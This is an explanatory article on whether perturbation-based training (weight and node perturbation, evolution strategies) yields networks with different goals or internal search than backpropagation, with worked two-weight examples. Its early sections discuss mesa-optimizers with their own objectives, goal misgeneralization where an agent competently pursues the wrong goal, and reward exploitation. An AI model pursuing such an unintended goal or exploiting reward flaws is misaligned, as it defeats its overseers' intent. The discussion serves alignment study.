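# Perturbation-based learning rules and gradient descent: does the training rule change a network's goals or internal search?

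## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called weights, that are set by training. The standard training method calculates, for all the weights at once, which way to adjust each one to reduce the network's errors. Another family of methods makes small random changes to the weights, checks whether the network did better, and keeps the changes that helped. Either can produce a network that does well at a task. But two networks with the same score may not work the same way inside, or pursue the same goal once the task changes. The question is whether the choice of training method affects a network's goals or how it reaches its decisions.

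### Weights, loss and the gradient

A network is made of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum before passing it on. Units form layers, and those between the input and output are called hidden units. A network that recognizes handwritten digits takes in the brightness of each pixel and outputs ten numbers, one per digit.

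Training needs a measure of how well the network is doing. A loss measures error, so lower is better, and the trainer usually gets it by comparing the network's output with a known right answer. A reward measures success, so higher is better. Rewards are typical of reinforcement learning, where the network picks actions, such as moves in a game, and receives points without being shown what the best action would have been. Flipping the sign of a reward turns it into a loss, but in practice the trainer normally has a formula for calculating a loss from the network's output, while a reward may come only as a score.

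The gradient of the loss is a list with one entry per weight. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight alone increased slightly. An entry of −6 means that raising the weight by 0.01 cuts the loss by roughly 0.06. Together, the entries give the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The learning rate sets the size of the step.

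One could estimate the gradient by nudging each weight in turn and rerunning the network, but a network with a million weights would need about a million runs per step. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient in one forward pass and one backward pass. During the forward pass, the computer stores the activity of every unit. It then uses the known formula for the loss to calculate how the loss changes with the output. The chain rule carries this derivative back one layer at a time, so each intermediate calculation is done only once. For each hidden unit, the computer multiplies the derivative at each unit it feeds by the connecting weight, adds up the results, and multiplies the sum by the slope of the hidden unit's activation function. The gradient entry for a weight is the activity coming in through it times the derivative at the unit it leads to.

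In *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described backpropagation for networks with hidden units and reported that those units came to represent important features of the task. Backpropagation only computes the gradient, and gradient descent uses it to update the weights. People often treat the two as the same, but the distinction matters here because some methods that learn from random trial and error still rely partly on backpropagation.

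A perturbation rule in its pure form has no backward pass, so it finds which way to move the weights by trying changes instead of calculating the direction as backpropagation does. *Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) studies a version in which the trainer adds random noise to the weights, measures how much the loss changed, and moves the weights along the noise if the loss fell. Part of the interest in such rules comes from neuroscience. *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (Lv, Gu and colleagues, 2024) lists what a brain would need to run backpropagation: matching connection strengths in both directions, an error signal computed globally, and separate forward and backward phases. A perturbation rule would require much less, because it can broadcast a single score to every synapse.

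### One unit, two weights

A single linear unit with two weights, a and b, is enough to illustrate most of the issues. Its inputs are 3 and 1, so its output is s = 3a + b. The target is 1, and the loss is (1 − s)².

Weights a and b both start at 0, so the output is 0 and the loss is 1. The derivative of the loss with respect to the output is −2(1 − s), which is −2 here. Weight a has an input of 3, so its entry in the gradient is −2 × 3 = −6. Weight b has an input of 1, so its entry is −2. Backpropagation computes the exact gradient, (−6, −2), in this way.

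With a learning rate of 0.01, the first step moves the weights to (0.06, 0.02) and the output to 0.2. The second moves them to (0.108, 0.036) and the output to 0.36. Each step removes a fifth of the remaining error, and the weights approach a = 0.3, b = 0.1, where the output is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and the loss is zero.

Any pair with b = 1 − 3a gives a perfect answer, so that point is one of a whole line of solutions. Raising a by some amount and lowering b by three times as much leaves the output unchanged. The direction (1, −3) is therefore a null direction, one along which the training score does not change. Gradient descent lands at (0.3, 0.1) because the gradient is always a multiple of the inputs, (3, 1), which is at right angles to (1, −3). The updates therefore never move the weights along the line.

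*Direction Matters* (Wu, Braverman and colleagues, 2020) gives the general version for linear regression with more weights than data points. Every gradient lies in the space spanned by the training inputs, so descent doesn't change the part of the starting weights outside that space. If descent reaches a perfect solution, it therefore reaches the one closest to the start. From a start at zero, this is the solution with the smallest weights overall, and the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the result in this form. If the start were a = 1, b = 0 instead, the same rule on the same data would finish at (0.4, −0.2).

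All of these solutions are equally good on the training input. On a fresh input, such as 1 and 1, they disagree:

| Weights (a, b) | Output on the training input (3, 1) | Output on a new input (1, 1) | Distance from (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.1) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| (1/3, 0) | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, −2) | 1 | −1 | 2.24 |

A trainer who only ever looked at the training loss could not tell these four units apart.

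### What counts as a goal

The word "goal" can suggest a small mind inside the network, so it is safer to define it by behaviour. A network's goal is what it competently steers towards when circumstances change. The definition requires competence because a network's mistakes don't reveal its goal. If a game-playing network blunders into a pit, we learn only that it lacks skill. The definition requires a change of circumstances because several goals may otherwise fit the network's behaviour equally well. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn identical rewards throughout training. The two goals lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors and some red objects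 that are not doors. The table above shows the same ambiguity for weights.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the behavioural idea precise by comparing two explanations of the path τ an agent takes in a changed environment. The first is that the path came from an agent pursuing some reward function R. The probability of τ is then the sum, over all candidate reward functions, of the chance of τ given R times the prior weight on R. The second is that the path came from a "device", a fixed policy that nothing has optimized, and the probability of τ is averaged over devices in the same way. If the agent explanation gives the observed paths the higher probability on average, the behaviour is goal-directed, and Bayes' rule then gives the reward functions that fit it best. If the behaviour is goal-directed but the intended reward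 is low, the agent is competently pursuing the wrong goal, which is goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) extends the notion beyond reinforcement learning and requires that the model still be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, so that a loss of ability isn't counted as a change of goal.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural tests depend on their designers' assumptions about goals and agents, and tests of a model's internals depend on how one interprets its internal states. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) also find no established method for attributing goals. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, they had a language model navigate grid mazes, some of which contained a key that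 opened nothing. The model picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves went towards it. These figures alone don't establish whether the model had a weak goal of collecting keys or was distracted.

The objection matters less for a comparison of training rules, though. If two networks learned the same task under different rules and then go to different places in the same altered maze, that difference is a fact, whatever we call it.

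### What counts as internal search

Internal search is a mechanism in which a network generates candidate actions or plans and compares them before acting. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) distinguishes behavioural study, which treats a model as a black box and looks at pairs of inputs and outputs, from mechanistic study, which examines the activations and weights that turn inputs into outputs.

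Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count a network as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They applied this test to a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets in which one careless push can make the level unsolvable. Earlier work had shown that networks of this type play better when they get extra computing time before a move. That could be a sign of planning, but a large enough set of learned rules of thumb might also benefit from the extra time. Bush and colleagues therefore decoded the network's intended box pushes from its internal activity and watched it drop a route that turned out to be blocked. They then altered the internal plan directly and saw the behaviour change to match, and only this last step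 shows that the plan influences what the network does.

Hubinger and colleagues also define their central term mechanistically. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective that the system itself represents. Gradient descent fits this definition because it searches through settings of the weights, and they call it the base optimizer. If the trained network also runs an optimization process with its own objective, they call the network a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" was coined as the opposite of "meta") and its objective the mesa-objective. Programmers don't specify the mesa-objective, which is whatever training happened to find that scored well. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the algorithm the network runs and doesn't imply a separate agent inside it.

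Their stock example of a non-optimizer is a bottle cap. The cap does no searching itself, but it reliably keeps water in the bottle because a person searched through possible designs.

A network can have a goal without internal search. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin in a game. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran competently to the right-hand end of the level. A few reflexes, such as running right and jumping over obstacles, could produce this behavior without any planning.

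The reverse case is a network that searches without having a goal. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, purely to predict the next item in artificial sequences. They found that the layers learned to fit a small model to the sequence so far, by taking gradient steps on its squared prediction error. The network therefore contains an optimization process with an objective, but it doesn't steer towards anything in the world. This process is not quite search in the sense of comparing several plans, because it improves a single candidate step by step. But a network that does compare plans can also lack a goal. If its way of scoring plans makes sense only on familiar inputs, then in a new setting it may keep comparing plans without consistently pursuing any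 outcome. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system coherent objectives, but acknowledge in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is either necessary or sufficient for them.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether the training rule changes a network's goals or its search combines three questions, and answering one does little to answer the others.

Hubinger and colleagues use "reachability" for whether a training rule can get to a solution from its starting weights. A set of weights may score very well and still be unreachable if every route to it runs through weights that score badly. They suspect reachability matters a good deal for mesa-optimizers, since a half-built search procedure may bring no benefit. In this respect they group gradient descent with genetic algorithms, as forms of local hill-climbing. Perturbation rules can reach good solutions in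 small networks. With one hidden layer, Inoue got about 97% accuracy on handwritten digits, against 97.5 to 98% for backpropagation, though after far more training. With five hidden layers, weight perturbation did not catch up.

Varma and Hassibi (2025), in *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression*, note that a model with many more weights than data typically has infinitely many perfect fits, and that the optimization algorithm's implicit bias, its built-in tendency toward some fits over others, determines which one training reaches. The starting point also matters, as the two-weight unit showed, and so does the way the weights are parameterized, which Zhao (2026) covers in a section of *From Approximation to Emergence*. The rules can differ in which fit they reach because the exact gradient has no component along the null direction (1, −3), while random noise in the weights generally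 does. Averaging reduces that noise, and Inoue argues that, under certain smoothness conditions, enough averaging brings weight perturbation arbitrarily close to a given stretch of gradient descent.

Different weights don't guarantee that those solutions differ in goal or in search. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their connections, may change every weight involved while the network computes exactly the same function. Even a real difference on new inputs, like the ones in the table, need not be a difference in anything worth calling a goal. However, Hubinger argued on the podcast AXRP that a network that searches and one that runs on rules of thumb can behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards, and that the biases of the training process determine which one results. Langosco and colleagues likewise expect that whether a network learns the wrong goal depends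 mostly on the inductive biases of "the model and training algorithm".

That phrase combines two things that a comparison of rules has to separate. A clean experiment would change the rule while keeping the architecture, data and starting weights the same. It would also have to match the networks' final scores, because a slow rule stopped early leaves a half-trained network, which may fail to plan simply because it isn't yet good at the task.

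## Trial and error over weights: weight perturbation and evolution strategies

Weight perturbation requires access to a network's weights, so that the trainer can add noise to them, and a score. In the version Inoue used on handwritten digits, one step goes like this:

1. Run the network on a batch of examples and record the loss.
2. For every weight, draw a random number from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ (the noise scale), and add it to the weight.
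3. Run the noisy network on the same batch and record the new loss.
4. Divide the change in loss by σ² and multiply it by the noise. This gives one number per weight, and the list serves as an estimate of the gradient.
5. Remove the noise and take an ordinary gradient descent step, using the estimate in place of the gradient.

Descent moves the weights in the direction of the noise if the noise lowered the loss, and in the opposite direction if it raised the loss. The step is larger when the loss changed more. Both runs have to use the same batch, because otherwise the loss might fall only because the second batch was easier.

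### One step on two weights

The two-weight unit has inputs 3 and 1 and a target of 1. With both weights at zero, its loss is 1 and its exact gradient is (−6, −2). Suppose σ is 0.01 and the random draw is (1, −2) in units of σ, so the noise is (0.01, −0.02). With this noise added to the weights, the unit outputs 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01, and its loss is 0.99² = 0.9801. The change in loss is −0.0199. Dividing by σ² = 0.0001 gives −199, and multiplying by the noise gives the gradient estimate (−1.99, 3.98).

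The estimate's entry for b has the wrong sign, so the update lowers b when an exact gradient step would raise it. With a learning rate of 0.01, the weights move to (0.0199, −0.0398). The loss still falls, to about 0.961, because raising a reduces it more than lowering b increases it. An exact gradient step would have reduced the loss to 0.64.

This is the credit assignment problem of working out which weights were responsible for a result. The trainer observes one number, the change in loss, and has to credit it to both weights. A single draw can move many individual weights the wrong way, but if the noise and the step are small enough, the step as a whole won't raise the loss on that batch, because the trainer has just measured the loss along that line.

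### Why the average is the gradient

A simpler kind of noise makes the averaging easy to follow. If the trainer adds either 0.01 or −0.01 to each weight, there are only four possible draws:

| Noise on (a, b) | Loss | Change in loss | Estimate for a | Estimate for b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.01, 0.01) | 0.9216 | −0.0784 | −7.84 | −7.84 |
| (0.01, −0.01) | 0.9604 | −0.0396 | −3.96 | 3.96 |
| (−0.01, 0.01) | 1.0404 | 0.0404 | −4.04 | 4.04 |
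| (−0.01, −0.01) | 1.0816 | 0.0816 | −8.16 | −8.16 |
| Average | | | −6 | −2 |

Half of the estimates for b have the wrong sign, but the average is exactly right because the estimates with the correct sign are about twice as large. When the noise on b pushes the output the same way as the noise on a, the loss changes a lot and b gets a large estimate with the correct sign. When the two push in opposite directions, the loss changes less, so the wrong-signed estimate is smaller. Flower and Jabri gave this explanation in *Summed Weight Neuron Perturbation* for why a network can learn from random nudges to many weights, even though each weight moves the right way only half the time.

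For small noise, the change in loss is roughly the sum, over all the weights, of each weight's gradient entry times its noise. To estimate the gradient entry for b, the trainer multiplies that sum by the noise on b and divides by σ². With two weights, a and b, the result has two terms. The first is b's gradient entry times b's squared noise over σ², which averages to b's gradient entry. The second is a's gradient entry times the product of the two noises over σ², which averages to zero because the noises are independent and have mean zero.

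On the draw (1, −2), the term from a was −6 × 1 × (−2) = 12 and the term from b was −2 × 4 = −8. Their sum is 4, which differs from the 3.98 above only because the loss is slightly curved. In a network with a million weights, the estimate for each weight contains 999,999 of these stray terms, so the noise grows with the size of the network.

Oripov, Dienstfrey and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling of hardware-compatible perturbative training algorithms*, prove the general result that, for sufficiently small perturbations, the estimate equals the gradient on average and its scatter shrinks towards zero as the trainer averages over more draws. Noise of a fixed size also introduces a systematic error, which Inoue shows is proportional to σ² for smooth losses. Making σ smaller reduces this error, but if σ is tiny, rounding errors can exceed the difference between two nearly equal losses, because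 computers store numbers with limited precision.

### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies (ES) average over many draws before each update. The trainer scores a whole population of noisy copies and then moves the weights by the score-weighted average of their noise. Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, give the algorithm for a score F that the trainer wants to raise:

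1. Choose starting weights θ, a noise scale σ, a learning rate α and a population size n.
2. Draw n noise vectors ε₁, …, εₙ. Each entry comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
3. Score every noisy copy: Fᵢ = F(θ + σεᵢ).
4. Update the weights: θ ← θ + (α / nσ) × (F₁ε₁ + … + Fₙεₙ).
5. Go back to step 2.

F can be almost anything that yields a number, such as the distance a simulated robot walks or the share of arithmetic problems a language model gets right.

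What ES climbs on average is the smoothed objective, which is the mean score over the cloud of noisy copies around θ:

J(θ) = E[F(θ + σε)]

Here E stands for the average over the noise. To find the gradient of J, write x for the weights of a noisy copy and p(x; θ) for the probability density of drawing that copy when the cloud is centred on θ. Then J is the integral of F(x) p(x; θ) over all x. Moving θ moves the cloud but does not change the score of any particular x, so the derivative falls on p alone:

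∇J(θ) = ∫ F(x) ∇p(x; θ) dx = E[F(x) ∇log p(x; θ)]

The second equality holds because ∇p = p ∇log p. For a bell curve, log p equals −|x − θ|² / 2σ² plus a constant. Its gradient with respect to θ is (x − θ)/σ², or ε/σ. Therefore:

∇J(θ) = (1/σ) E[F(θ + σε) ε]

Step 4 of the algorithm estimates this average from n samples and multiplies it by the learning rate. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) gives the same derivation for other smooth families of noise. The derivation never differentiates F, so F may have jumps or flat stretches.

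For the two-weight unit, smoothing doesn't change the gradient's direction. The average loss over the cloud is (1 − s)² + 10σ², and the extra term doesn't depend on the weights. Smoothing does matter if the trainer records only a pass or a fail, with a pass for any output above 0.02. At the origin the output is 0, so a very small change to the weights still gives a fail, and the ordinary gradient is zero. With σ at 0.01, about 26% of the noisy copies pass. The noise in those copies points along (3, 1) on average, so ES still has a direction to follow.

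### Baselines, mirrored pairs and normalized scores

The algorithm above uses raw scores, which work badly in small populations. For the earlier draw (1, −2), leaving out the comparison with the unperturbed loss gives an estimate of 0.9801 / 0.01 × (1, −2), or about (98, −196). Descent would take a huge step against the noise, even though the noise lowered the loss. Almost all of that estimate comes from the loss being close to 1 throughout the neighbourhood. This part cancels over a large enough population because the noise has mean zero, but subtracting a baseline from the scores first takes less computation. Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the average update unchanged.

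Mirrored sampling uses each noise vector ε twice, adding it to the weights in one run and subtracting it in the other. The estimate is the difference between the two scores, divided by 2σ and multiplied by ε. For the draw (1, −2), the two losses are 0.9801 and 1.0201, and the estimate is (−2, 4). The subtraction cancels whatever the two runs have in common, including the curvature that had turned 4 into 3.98. Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, point out that it also cancels the difficulty of the questions when both copies of a language model answer the same ones. Mirroring does not fix credit assignment, and b still gets the wrong sign.

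Mirrored pairs need two runs for every direction. Kaya and Hashemi instead compared each copy's score with the mean of all the other copies' scores, which needs no extra runs. At the same number of runs, this halved the mean squared error of the estimate in the layers of a language model. In fourteen fine-tuning settings, on models with up to 14 billion weights, the method did significantly better than mirrored pairs in eleven and significantly worse in none, at equal running time.

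Most implementations also normalize the scores, so that one learning rate suits both early training, when scores may be tiny, and late training. Salimans and colleagues replaced each score with its rank in the population. This keeps a single outlier from dominating the update, and they found that it also made ES less likely to get stuck early in a poor solution. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) instead subtracts the population's mean score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. Normalization changes the objective that the rule optimizes. With ranks, the update ignores how much better one copy scored than the next, so it no longer follows the gradient of the average raw score.

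### Seeds and scores

ES is easy to split across many computers. A pseudorandom number generator produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed, so a seed of a few digits can replace a noise vector with a million entries. In the parallel version that Salimans and colleagues describe, every worker (a processor with its own copy of the weights) has a list of all the workers' seeds. Each worker scores one noisy copy of the weights and sends the score to the others. It then regenerates the others' noise from their seeds, computes the weighted sum, and gets the same new weights as the others. Workers that train by backpropagation have to exchange gradients with one entry for every weight.

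With this saving, training a simulated humanoid to walk took about 11 hours on one machine with 18 processor cores and 10 minutes on 1,440 cores.

Seeds also save memory, which matters more for language models. Thirty noisy copies of a model with billions of weights would need thirty times the memory of one. Qiu and colleagues kept one copy per process and added noise to it layer by layer. After scoring it, they reset the random number generator to the same seed, regenerated the noise and subtracted it.

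### Finite differences, SPSA and ES

The literature uses several names for closely related methods. They differ mainly in how many weights the trainer changes in each run:

| Method | What changes in each run | Runs per update, for d weights |
|---|---|---|
| One-weight-at-a-time finite differences | One weight, by a fixed amount | d + 1, or 2d with nudges in both directions |
| Simultaneous perturbation (SPSA) | Every weight, by the same amount with a random sign | 2 |
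| ES | Every weight, by bell-curve noise | n, or 2n with mirrored pairs |

Finite differences that change one weight at a time have no credit assignment problem. Raising a alone by 0.01 lowers the loss to 0.9409, which gives −5.91 for its gradient entry, and raising b alone gives −1.99. Nudging each weight in both directions gives −6 and −2 exactly. However, the number of runs needed grows with the number of weights.

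In *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, Spall presents SPSA as a general tool for problems with no usable formula for the gradient, with uses in feedback control, signal processing and experimental design. SPSA estimates the gradient from only two runs, however many weights there are. If both weights of the small unit get +0.01 in one run and −0.01 in the other, the losses are 0.9216 and 1.0816, and SPSA estimates −8 for each weight. Standard SPSA divides by each weight's noise, where ES multiplies by it. If the noise is plus or minus a fixed amount, the two estimates differ only by a constant factor. With bell-curve noise, dividing could produce huge estimates, because some of the noise values are very close to zero. The name is used loosely in practice, and Salimans and colleagues treat SPSA as another name for the bell-curve version.

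The methods also lie on a continuum. Salimans and colleagues note that each worker could perturb only some of the weights, and that if each perturbed just one, ES would become ordinary finite differences.

Raisbeck, Allen and colleagues (2019) proved in *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* that as the number of weights and the population both grow, the ES estimate converges to the one from finite differences along random directions, up to a constant that the learning rate can absorb. With finite differences, the trainer measures the slope along each noise vector by dividing the change in score by the vector's length. Their version of ES subtracts no baseline and treats all noise vectors as if they had the same length. The missing baseline adds an error that averages zero and shrinks with the square root of the population size. The lengths become almost equal when there are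 many weights. With a million weights and σ at 0.01, a typical noise vector has a length of 10, with a standard deviation of only 0.007.

But a length of 10 may be a long way in weight space, even though each weight moves by only about 0.01. If the loss curves noticeably over that distance, ES and random-direction finite differences agree with each other but not with backpropagation. Sarkar and colleagues showed that, under fairly general smoothness conditions, ES recovers the exact gradient in the limit if the noise scale σ shrinks faster than one over the square root of the number of weights. If σ shrinks at exactly that rate, the loss's higher derivatives can still affect the update, and if it shrinks more slowly, the update can grow without bound.

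*A Scalable Finite Difference Method for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Allen, Raisbeck and Lee, 2022) describes the same distinction in terms of bias. ES gives an unbiased estimate of the smoothed objective's gradient for any σ, while finite differences give an estimate of the gradient at θ itself, with a bias that shrinks as the nudges get smaller.

Whether the smoothing matters in practice depends partly on how much noise people use. With small noise, ES follows the gradient backpropagation would compute, plus random error. With larger noise, it optimizes a different objective that penalizes weights whose neighbours score badly, so it tends towards flat regions. Raisbeck and colleagues thought ES more likely owed its successes to approximating the ordinary gradient than to the smoothing, though their proof doesn't settle that.

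### From analogue chips to language models

The name "weight perturbation" comes from work on training neural networks on analogue chips. Backpropagation on such a chip needs connections that carry signals both ways and circuits that compute the slope of each unit's activation function. *Weight Perturbation* (Jabri and Flower, 1992) avoided both by changing one weight at a time by a small amount and measuring the change in error, so the chip needed little more than the circuits that already ran the network. This method applies finite differences to one weight at a time, without random noise.

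Jabri and Flower also compared weight perturbation with backpropagation. On XOR, a toy task in which the output should be 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, both methods learned all four cases in 145 iterations and ended with weights too similar to tell apart on a plot. In a version of the network with feedback loops, the methods started from the same weights but ended with different ones. Jabri and Flower thought different step sizes might have caused this. On electrical recordings from inside the heart, both methods classified 91% of 2,600 test cases correctly.

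*A Parallel Gradient Descent Method for Learning in Analog VLSI Neural Networks* pointed out that nudging one weight at a time wastes a chip's ability to carry out many operations at once. Flower and Jabri's later method nudged all of a unit's incoming weights together, and on the heart recordings it needed about a twentieth as many runs.

Evolution strategies (ES) originated separately, in work that Ingo Rechenberg and Hans-Paul Schwefel began in Berlin in the mid-1960s. Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI brought them to deep learning in 2017. On 51 Atari games, they compared an hour of ES training on 720 processors with the published results of A3C, a standard reinforcement learning method that relies on backpropagation. ES did better on 23 games and worse on 28, using about the same amount of computation but roughly three times as many game frames. The networks had at most a few million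 weights, and for years most researchers assumed that ES could not train much larger ones.

Qiu and colleagues tested that assumption on seven language models with between half a billion and 8 billion weights, perturbing every weight and using a population of only 30. The task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. ES raised the 3-billion-weight Qwen model from 10% to 60.5% correct. The best result from GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores each answer against others to the same question and updates by backpropagation, was 32.5%. ES scored higher than the reinforcement learning methods on all seven models, using the same settings throughout, while the other methods were tuned separately for each model. Qiu and colleagues also report that ES was less prone to exploit flaws in the reward.

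In *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (ICML 2026), Qiu and colleagues claim the first successful use of ES on all the weights of a billion-parameter language model. Whether it was the first depends on how broadly ES is defined, because Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned language models in 2023 with MeZO, a method based on SPSA that uses one direction and two runs per update. Qiu and colleagues count MeZO as a forerunner, and say it saved memory but did no better than other methods.

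The remaining obstacle was speed, because a processor has to generate and move separate noise for every copy and every layer, which takes longer than the arithmetic in a large model. Sarkar and colleagues' method, EGGROLL, therefore builds the noise for each weight matrix by multiplying two thin matrices. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, full noise requires almost 17 million random numbers, while the thinnest version requires 8,192. Each copy's noise is very restricted, but it differs from copy to copy, so the weighted sum over all copies can still change the matrix in every direction. EGGROLL made training large models with large populations about a hundred times faster.

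They used populations of up to 1,048,576 to train a small language model from scratch with weights stored as 8-bit integers. The model reached a test loss of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer trained by backpropagation with the same batch size. But the two networks had different architectures, and the ES run used around 180 times as many GPU-hours. They also fine-tuned a language model with 14 billion weights, which raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest from 13% to 30%.

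The thin noise complicates the claim that ES follows a gradient. Kaya and Hashemi showed that EGGROLL's average update is a distorted version of the smoothed objective's gradient, and need not be the gradient of any objective. On one function they constructed, the average update moves the weights away from a peak. The distortion disappears for quadratic functions and shrinks with σ² for other smooth functions, so it may be slight in ordinary use.

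### How ES differs from selection

ES is literally trial and error over internal configurations. Each trial is a complete network with every connection slightly altered, which the trainer runs and scores. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017) calls this "guess and check" on parameters. The network's behaviour can be deterministic. Qiu and colleagues had every perturbed model pick the most probable next word each time, so any difference in score between two models came from their weights.

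A trial is informative only if the altered weights change what the network does. Salimans and colleagues found that, with the usual architecture for Atari, networks with altered weights tended on some games to take the same action whatever was on the screen. They fixed this by rescaling activity inside the network, which made it respond more to small changes in the image.

ES uses the outcomes of its trials quite differently from natural selection. Goodman's *Analog VLSI neural network with digital perturbative learning* describes a chip that comes closer to natural selection. It perturbs all of its weights at once, keeps the change if the error falls, and discards it otherwise. On the two-weight unit, this chip would keep the noise (0.01, −0.02) and discard (−0.01, 0.02), which raises the loss to 1.0201. Weight perturbation learns as much from the second draw as from the first. The second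 draw gives the estimate (−2.01, 4.02), almost the same as the first, because a step against the noise that raised the loss is a step along the noise that lowered it.

Genetic algorithms also keep winners, usually a group of them, which they copy and mutate to form the next generation. When the mutations are tiny, the surviving changes still reduce the loss on average, so the difference from ES is partly one of degree. But the networks that survive in a genetic algorithm have already been tested, whereas ES discards every noisy copy and moves to new weights that haven't been tested. If one copy in a hundred lands on an excellent but isolated setting of the weights, a genetic algorithm can keep that exact copy. ES moves the centre of its cloud of copies only part of the way towards it, and the next hundred copies may all miss it.

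## Trial and error over activity and actions: node perturbation and REINFORCE

Weight perturbation treats a network as a black box that turns weights into a score. A trainer usually knows more than that, because a weight can affect the score only through its unit's summed input. Node perturbation makes use of this by adding noise to each unit's sum and leaving the weights alone during the trial:

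1. Run the network on an example and record the loss.
2. Run it again on the same example, but add a separate random number ξ to the summed input of each unit. Each ξ comes from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
3. For each unit, divide the change in loss by σ² and multiply it by that unit's noise. This estimates how fast the loss changes with the unit's sum.
4. For each weight, multiply its unit's estimate by the input that came in through the weight.
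5. Take a gradient descent step, using these numbers in place of the gradient.

### From a unit's noise to its weights

The two-weight unit from earlier has inputs 3 and 1, and both weights are zero. If σ is 0.01 and the noise added to the sum is also 0.01, the output rises from 0 to 0.01 and the loss falls from 1 to 0.9801, a change of −0.0199. Dividing this change by σ² and multiplying by the noise gives an estimated gradient of −1.99 for the sum. Multiplying that by the inputs gives (−5.97, −1.99) for the weights, close to the exact gradient of (−6, −2).

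The earlier trial of weight perturbation changed the output and the loss by the same amounts as this trial of node perturbation, so both gave the trainer the same information about the score. The weight perturbation estimate had the wrong sign for b because that method assigns credit to each weight according to the weight's own noise. Node perturbation assigns credit to the sum, then divides it among the weights in proportion to their inputs.

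When the noise is drawn from a bell curve, the length of the estimate still varies. A draw of 0.02 gives (−23.76, −7.92), which is about four times too long, and a draw close to zero gives an estimate close to zero. But for a single unit and small noise, the estimate always points in the right direction.

In a larger network, the estimates for each unit average out to roughly that unit's derivative, for the same reason as with noise on the weights. Raising a weight slightly changes the sum by that amount times the weight's input, so the chain rule supplies the remaining factor. For the weight from input j to unit i, with learning rate η and a change in loss of δL, the update is:

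Δwᵢⱼ = −(η / σ²) × δL × ξᵢ × xⱼ

*Weight Perturbation Learning Performs Similarly or Better than Node Perturbation* (Züge, Klos and Memmesheimer, 2022) points out that multiplying by xⱼ is itself a small step of backpropagation. This step works only if inputs add up linearly, so any part of a neuron that combines its inputs differently needs its own noise. *Node Perturbation Can Effectively Train Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (Dalm, van Gerven and Ahmad, 2026) compares the node perturbation update with the one from backpropagation. Both multiply the unit's input by a learning signal, which backpropagation computes exactly and node perturbation estimates from noise.

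The credit assignment problem returns with two units. Suppose a second unit has the same inputs, zero weights and a target of 3. The total loss is 1 + 9 = 10. If the noise is 0.01 on the first unit and −0.01 on the second, the total loss rises to 10.0402, because the second unit's error grows by more than the first unit's shrinks. The first unit's estimate is then (12.06, 4.02), so both of its weights move the wrong way. Averaging still fixes this, and there is less to average away than with noise on the weights. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 units has a million weights, but each estimate contains stray terms from only 999 other units. Researchers have therefore usually expected node perturbation to learn faster than weight perturbation. *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, by Werfel, Xie and Seung, works out the comparison mathematically.

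In a deep network, noise added to an early layer also disturbs every later layer. For each unit, the standard rule accounts only for the noise added directly to it. Dalm and colleagues instead use the whole change in the unit's summed input between the clean and noisy runs. Their method doesn't require a record of the noise, so it could run on hardware whose noise can't be measured. But these changes are not independent across units, which can skew the update.

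### Updates stay along the inputs

Whatever the noise was, every update in the formula is a multiple of the unit's inputs, which are (3, 1) for the two-weight unit. So node perturbation can't move the weights along the null direction (1, −3). Starting from zero, it moves them toward (0.3, 0.1), as gradient descent does. Under weight perturbation, whenever the loss changes, the part of the noise along (1, −3) leaves a lasting change in the weights.

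Züge and colleagues analysed linear networks whose inputs vary in only a few independent directions. Weight perturbation makes all the weights fluctuate, including those that don't affect the task. Under node perturbation, a weight whose input is always zero never changes, and neither does any combination of weights that the inputs never excite. The researchers suggest that experimenters could use this difference to find out which of the two rules a brain uses.

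In a deeper network, the restriction prevents drift along only some of the null directions. If a hidden unit is linear, for example, doubling its incoming weights and halving its outgoing ones leaves the network's output unchanged. The inputs excite these weights, so node perturbation can still make them drift in that direction.

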